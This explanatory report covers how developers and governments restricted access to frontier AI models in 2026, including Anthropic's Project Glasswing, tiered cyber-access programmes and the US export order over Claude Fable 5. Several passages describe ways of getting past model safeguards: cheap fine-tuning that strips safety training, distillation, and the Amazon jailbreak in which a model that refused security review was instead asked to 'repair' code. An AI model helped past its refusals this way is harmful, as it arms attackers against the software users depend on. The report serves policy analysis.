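# Restricted access to the most capable AI models and its effects on open-model developers

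## Hosted models, open weights and the means of limiting access

Restricted access to an AI model means limiting who may use it, by what route, and how soon after its completion. Developers and governments apply such limits mainly to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Their main worry in 2026 was computer security, since a model that can find and repair software flaws can also help an attacker exploit them. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in steps and called this a "staged release". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the restrictions of 2026 as a consolidation of that practice, with governments now also claiming a say in who gets access.

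In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it chose. That year the US government also asked developers to let it examine their strongest models before release. In June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two later Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for about two and a half weeks. Claude Mythos Preview (April) and Claude Mythos 5 (June) are different releases, despite their similar names.

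People shut out by these limits can use models that other developers publish for anyone to download. These models are generally weaker than the best restricted ones, but users can run them without asking permission, alter them, and build software around them that improves their performance. How well they substitute for a model that a developer or government withholds depends on what users can add and on the lag, meaning the months between a closed model's release and that of the first downloadable model of equal measured ability. RUSI argues that public debate focuses too much on closed models and too little on tools, infrastructure and the operator's skill, but grants that in mid-2026 closed models were still better at the hardest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw.

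### Where the weights sit

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture (the plan of the calculations that use them) and enough computing power can run the model. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Lv (2026), *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The published weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

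A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Users send requests through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another), and receive only the answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so the model can run on any suitable machine. Many companies and journalists call such models "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids that term because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

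The provider of a hosted model can see what people do with it. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company monitors its GPT-5.6 models. Classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and suspect, check each answer as the model produces it. If they detect a possible violation in a high-risk area, the system may pause while a larger model reviews the conversation, and it withholds the answer if the larger model finds a violation. OpenAI may then look through other conversations on the same account. A developer who has published weights cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines.

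Hosting also lets the provider shut off access to a model. Anthropic received the US government's order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 pm on 12 June and announced the same day that it was removing both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way, because people copy the file and pass it on. The developer can control its use only through the licence. According to Willison, Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, required companies above a certain size to display the model's name. More ambitious terms are hard to enforce. For example, Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited.

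The last difference is who can change the model. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, which alters its weights and therefore its behaviour. Providers of hosted models sometimes sell fine-tuning as a service, on their own terms. Anyone who holds open weights can fine-tune the model themselves, whether to adapt it to a language or a trade or to remove its safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. It also cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so a user may do this unintentionally.

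In practice the two kinds of model overlap. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July. Until then, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), outside developers could not inspect, modify or run it. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, far too much for a home computer's memory, so small users will probably rent the model from a company with the servers to run it. Like any other host, that company can monitor their use and cut off access. Open weights still let customers move the same model to another host or run it in-house.

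### Scaffolds, distillation, jailbreaks and export controls

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its task, repeats attempts and checks results. It may check them with a verifier, which is a test or program that distinguishes correct results from wrong ones. OpenAI sells a simple scaffold with GPT-5.6. In the "ultra" setting, four agents work on a task in parallel by default, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026). Users can also build their own scaffolds around either hosted or open models. RUSI describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that, by Anthropic's account, put custom scaffolding around a commercially available model in late 2025 and automated most of an operation against about thirty targets.

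Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer might send a hosted model many thousands of questions and train a second model on the answers. The second model gains some of the first model's ability, even though the first model's weights never leave the provider's servers. ChatAI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Restricted Mythos 5 Model* (2026) describes safeguards in Fable 5 that automatically reroute certain requests related to distillation, cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

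A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, from narrow ones, which work only in particular circumstances. Anthropic says the jailbreak behind the June order was narrow and consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read a specific body of code and fix any flaws in it. The company believes no provider can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days to study and block attacks. Someone who has an open model's weights can remove its refusals altogether by fine-tuning it.

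An export control is a law that requires government permission to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Governments have long applied such laws to things that cross a border. The order of 12 June went further, covering foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

### Five points at which access can be limited

Getting an answer from a model requires chips to run it, its weights, and usually a company that operates the service. That company may ask who the user is, and it can inspect the answer before sending it. A developer or a government can limit access at each of these points.

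Frontier models need specialised chips, so a government that controls chip sales can slow a foreign developer without restricting the models themselves. The US rule on remote use of chips, in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026).

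Weights can be controlled only before they are published. A developer can keep them secret, or a state can require a licence to send them abroad. China's draft export controls of 16 October could restrict the export of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities (Chan, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026). The draft left out use through APIs, websites and apps (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026), so a Chinese company could still sell foreigners access to a hosted model. It also exempted technology already made public through open-source release (Xinhua, *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies*, 2026). The United States loosened its controls a month later, when the November chip rule also removed AI model weights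 from its list of controlled items. The previous administration had added them in January 2025.

In a restricted preview, the operator of a hosted service opens it only to approved users before, or instead of, general release. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a restricted preview at the government's request. It opened the models to everyone on 9 July, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026). The June executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before any other trusted partner sees it, but participation is voluntary. The administration finished the framework for these reviews by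 its August deadline but would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

A government can also leave the service running and exclude a class of people from it. The export order of June 2026 excluded users by nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that AI developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality.

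Finally, a provider can give almost anyone access to a model and filter its outputs. Anthropic took this approach with Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* compares the two June models and lists safety classifiers only for Fable 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic initially limited it to selected partners.

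Filtering outputs, checking nationality and keeping a list of approved users all require a host who is willing or obliged to do it. Once a developer has published the weights, a government that wants to limit their use can do little except restrict the supply of chips. A scaffold is ordinary software that users write themselves, so none of the five points covers it directly.

### Events from April to November 2026

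| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations only | Anthropic |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary government review before release | White House |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners | Nolan; ChatAI |
| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
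| 26 June | OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the export order; access returns on 1 July | Anthropic |
| 9 July | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to all users | Android Authority |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3 as a hosted model | Axios |
| 27 July | Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3 | Lv |
| 3 August | The White House announces that the review framework is complete | Axios |
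| 16 October | China publishes draft export controls on 23 AI technologies | Xinhua |
| 19 November | The US rule on remote use of chips takes effect | Morrison Foerster |

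## How a developer limits a preview to chosen users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic began giving chosen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and its skill at attacking software came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting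 the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel into an attack that gives an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

Anyone else with the model could have done the same, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that would reliably stop them. It also expected other developers to have equally capable models soon. It therefore decided to let the organisations behind the most widely used software repair their code first, which Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes as giving defenders "a head start". Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

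### Choosing the users

Anthropic named eleven outside partners at launch: the large technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Amazon Web Services (AWS); the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Most had no application to fill in. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), AWS kept a list of customers permitted to use the model, and its staff would contact them. Open-source maintainers, however, could ask for access through an existing Anthropic scheme.

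Anthropic expected partners to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, test compiled programs, secure devices on their networks and carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to see how it would fail. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). It asked partners to share findings and good practice with each other only "to the extent they're able", but committed itself to a public report within 90 days. The first update came on 22 May, after 45 days.

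On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) puts the new total at roughly 200. The new organisations included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most of the new organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Analytics Insight listed Samsung, SK Hynix, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the reported members. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so fewer than 200 may have been using the model when the US export order came on 12 June.

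Those requirements matter because an outsider who breaks into a partner's systems may also gain access to the model. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 on 9 June and also applied it to Mythos 5, including traffic through cloud partners. The company logged each time a person looked at the data.

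### One model in two forms

In June, Anthropic replaced a single withheld model with two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. The two versions differ in their safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request in a restricted area such as cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the service tells the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners could move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted and cost less than half as much.

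The two versions are nearly identical for most users but differ for security specialists. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8, but only modestly above Mythos Preview, in tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 was in effect handling those tasks. The public release therefore gave defenders outside the programme very little of the ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

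On 2 June Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release, but on 9 June it said its own were robust enough. An outside bug bounty, which paid people to break the safeguards, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Part of the reason for the change is that Anthropic set its classifiers to catch too much, including some harmless requests, so that it could release the model sooner.

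Anthropic has since narrowed these safeguards. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, which accompanied the September versions, says that Fable 5.1 is allowed to find vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing and for scanning compiled programs still go to Opus models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, which gives a rough idea of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance on ordinary technical work.

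Anthropic released the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Everyone can still use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the original price of Mythos Preview. Since 30 November, verified security teams in the US public sector have also been able to use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

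### From invitation to application

On 6 October Anthropic largely replaced the invitation list with an application process. It merged Glasswing with an older scheme that had let vetted security workers use Opus and Sonnet, the company's less capable models, with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members moved into the highest of three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the rules for each tier.

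| Tier | Who may apply | Main work allowed | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

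Individuals prove their identity with official photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their registration number and confirm that they have certain security controls. Applicants for the upper tiers must also show evidence of their work, and Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every tier. It normally requires participants to let it keep their data, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (LeMagIT, 2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for a model without its usual filters.

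A developer can also give users a model's results without direct access to the model. Since 21 August, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, can use Mythos 5 to run scans. The product returns a list of flaws and suggested patches for code the customer owns, but the customer cannot ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, and says that security companies are building the model into their own products in the same way.

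OpenAI had adopted a tiered system earlier, called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three tiers. The public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group that protects critical infrastructure gets GPT-5.5-Cyber. The company illustrated the difference with a known flaw in the web software React. The public model refused to write a working exploit for the flaw, while the version for verified defenders wrote one but refused to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to run the exploit against a live server and tested it locally by breaking into a vulnerable test service.

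OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It had already put the ability into a public product, behind filters, and was controlling who had permission to use it. Anthropic withheld its entire model in April, even from people who wanted it for work unrelated to security, and took the same approach as OpenAI only in June. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview were roughly on par. Mythos Preview scored narrowly higher on one major test.

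### What the partners found, and what maintainers repaired

Anthropic said that by 22 May it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before.

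The figures for open-source software are more informative because outsiders checked some of them. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 projects and got 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical. The model was therefore much better at finding flaws than at judging their severity. Anthropic projects nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source code, assuming that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones.

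Repairs came far more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, relayed the totals for flaws of every severity to an open-source security mailing list, with 1,596 reported across 281 projects and 97 patched. Some of the gap is due to timing, since maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it is published, and Anthropic may have missed unannounced fixes. But Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding to the load on already overworked maintainers. For each report, someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write a patch that breaks nothing else. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

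Companies using Claude Security had meanwhile patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. At least in those weeks, having people with the time and authority to change the code seems to have mattered more than having the strongest model.

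By October the total had grown to more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to 三村 (2026). That month, Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Did defenders get a head start?

The argument for a head start assumes that defenders can use the model for a while before attackers have anything similar, and that they repair enough in that time to come out ahead. That time was short, as OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, only a few weeks after Glasswing began. From then on, keeping comparable abilities from attackers depended partly on how well OpenAI's filters worked, which Anthropic's choice of partners could not affect. On 2 June Anthropic still expected that many other companies would need six to twelve months to build models of this class, and that they might release some without safeguards.

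The second condition is harder to meet. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes in one of Anthropic's tests to write an exploit for a Windows kernel flaw that was already public. Once attackers have such models, publishing a flaw could put everyone who has not installed the fix at risk within an hour. Finding flaws early may therefore harm users who are slow to patch, even though it helps those who patch quickly. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* also warns that a large stock of known but unrepaired flaws could itself become a target for thieves.

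Many of the slow patchers are organisations that Glasswing did not admit. A selection rule based on harm to 100 million people leaves out nearly every small firm. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had about 200 partners. Anthropic replies that everyone who uses a partner's software benefits when the partner fixes it, and that public models already find many flaws, though not the subtlest ones. This is a reasonable case for starting with widely shared software, but that approach helps less when a hospital has a custom system that no partner will repair. The October rules help more, because even a small testing firm without formal accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document its work.

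Defenders outside the United States have had less reliable access. The June expansion was international, but the export order interrupted access to Mythos 5 the same month. The US government then let Anthropic restore it to selected organisations first (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). In September Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to some US organisations, and said it was working with the government to admit foreign partners as quickly as possible. A foreign bank or water company may therefore lose access because of a US government decision unrelated to its own conduct.

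Volunteer maintainers received the reports before most of the help. In April, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for using its models. In October it opened the lowest access tier to individual maintainers and launched a free scanning service for projects that request it. The models can draft patches, but maintainers still have to find time to review them.

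Independent checks cover only some of Anthropic's claims. At launch the company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, about 99% of them still unrepaired, but did not report how many it had validated. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* said the announcement had "elements of a publicity stunt" and compared it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. Later evidence makes it hard to dismiss the model's abilities as publicity. The independent reviewers confirmed most of the flaws they examined, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. Neither result shows whether withholding the model made anyone safer. The figure of 10,000 flaws rests largely on partners' reports to Anthropic, which delays publishing details so that attackers cannot use them.

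Exclusivity was also commercially useful. The Batch's article pointed out that Anthropic had little to lose by building interest in a model while preparing to sell it. Partners such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, gained too, because for months they had a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. Anthropic can answer that it paid for much of the early use and released a public version after two months. In April, it also suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over this kind of work. Under the October rules, Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and the US government takes part in reviews for the top tier.

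## The US export-control order of June 2026 and its legal basis

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday the US Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. Commerce withdrew the order after eighteen days, before any court had ruled on it, so it is still unclear whether the law allows a similar order.

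### From release to shutdown

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government knew about it by 12 June. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would neither confirm nor deny this when a House committee questioned him in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

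Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, in talks before the order was issued, Anthropic argued that the bypass was relatively simple and showed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could do the same things, but officials were not persuaded. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

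In the letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that until further notice the company needed an individual licence to supply the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

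US export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any organisation incorporated abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* guidance also exempts people with a protected immigration status. A permanent resident in Ohio could therefore lawfully have kept using Fable 5, while a German engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco on a visa could not. Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart in real time, so both lost access. The order itself shut out foreign employees of US companies and security teams at partners abroad, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

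Some organisations kept access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model from April. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, and Cisco both told Bloomberg that they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Project Glasswing, but learned after the order that it would no longer get access. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept access. It had said that the order did not affect its other models, but one sentence of Lutnick's letter referred simply to "the Mythos or Fable models", and a cautious company might have read that as including Mythos Preview.

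### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks gave the administration's account on X the next day. Sacks co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and used to be the White House's AI "czar", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He also said the administration had acted reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 could return to general release as soon as possible, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

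On 12 June Anthropic said that it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known flaws. On 30 June it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then it had repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique did not give access to any of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

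If those tests are right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, because a licence requirement on Anthropic does not limit the use of models from Moonshot, a Chinese company.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, was the only outside expert to describe the Amazon paper in detail. Anthropic had shown it to her privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

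Moussouris is well qualified to judge because she helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. But Anthropic chose her to read the paper, and she had also signed an open letter in which nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions. She acknowledges that her colleagues who signed had not read the paper, so their support is better evidence of how much they valued the models than of what the test found.

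The two sides largely agree that Fable 5 did something its safeguards were supposed to stop, and that it found real flaws. They disagree about how much harm an attacker could do with the technique. Anthropic says it only got through to requests that were probably harmless and that its filters blocked as a precaution. The administration offered less detail. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, and when the House committee asked Kessler for the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description of a cyber weapon, although the public knows of it through Anthropic.

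Some observers suspected a political motive for the export order. In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. A federal judge struck down that designation in August as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but the ruling did not concern the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other comparably capable models, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order. However, later in June the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, although it did not issue a legal order as it had with Anthropic. The request suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

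### What changed before Commerce lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a list of questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested those models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They requested answers by 26 June.

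On that day Lutnick gave partial permission. He wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that an annex to the letter listed the organisations that no longer needed a licence. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first because the government could approve its users one organisation at a time.

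Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result "a fragile truce". Anthropic still had to work with the government on readmitting the remaining US and foreign partners to Mythos 5.

The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which partly confirms Moussouris's warning that a fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed nothing dangerous, so by the company's own account the classifier cannot have improved safety much, and its main benefit was probably helping to get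 the order lifted.

Anthropic also made promises that covered future models as well as the jailbreak that had prompted the order. It would give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and would assign staff to help the testers. It would also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Lutnick had already mentioned a promise to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases" in his letter of 26 June.

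The dispute had also shown that developers and officials had no common way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a shared method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's tests, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure.

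### The letter's two legal grounds

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company can normally check a public list to see whether its product needs a licence for a particular country. BIS can instead use an "is informed" letter to notify one company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation.

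Commerce has regularly used "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters are also quick to issue. Kessler testified that BIS does not need formal approval for them from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. The scope of Lutnick's June letter was new, since it covered every foreign person in the world.

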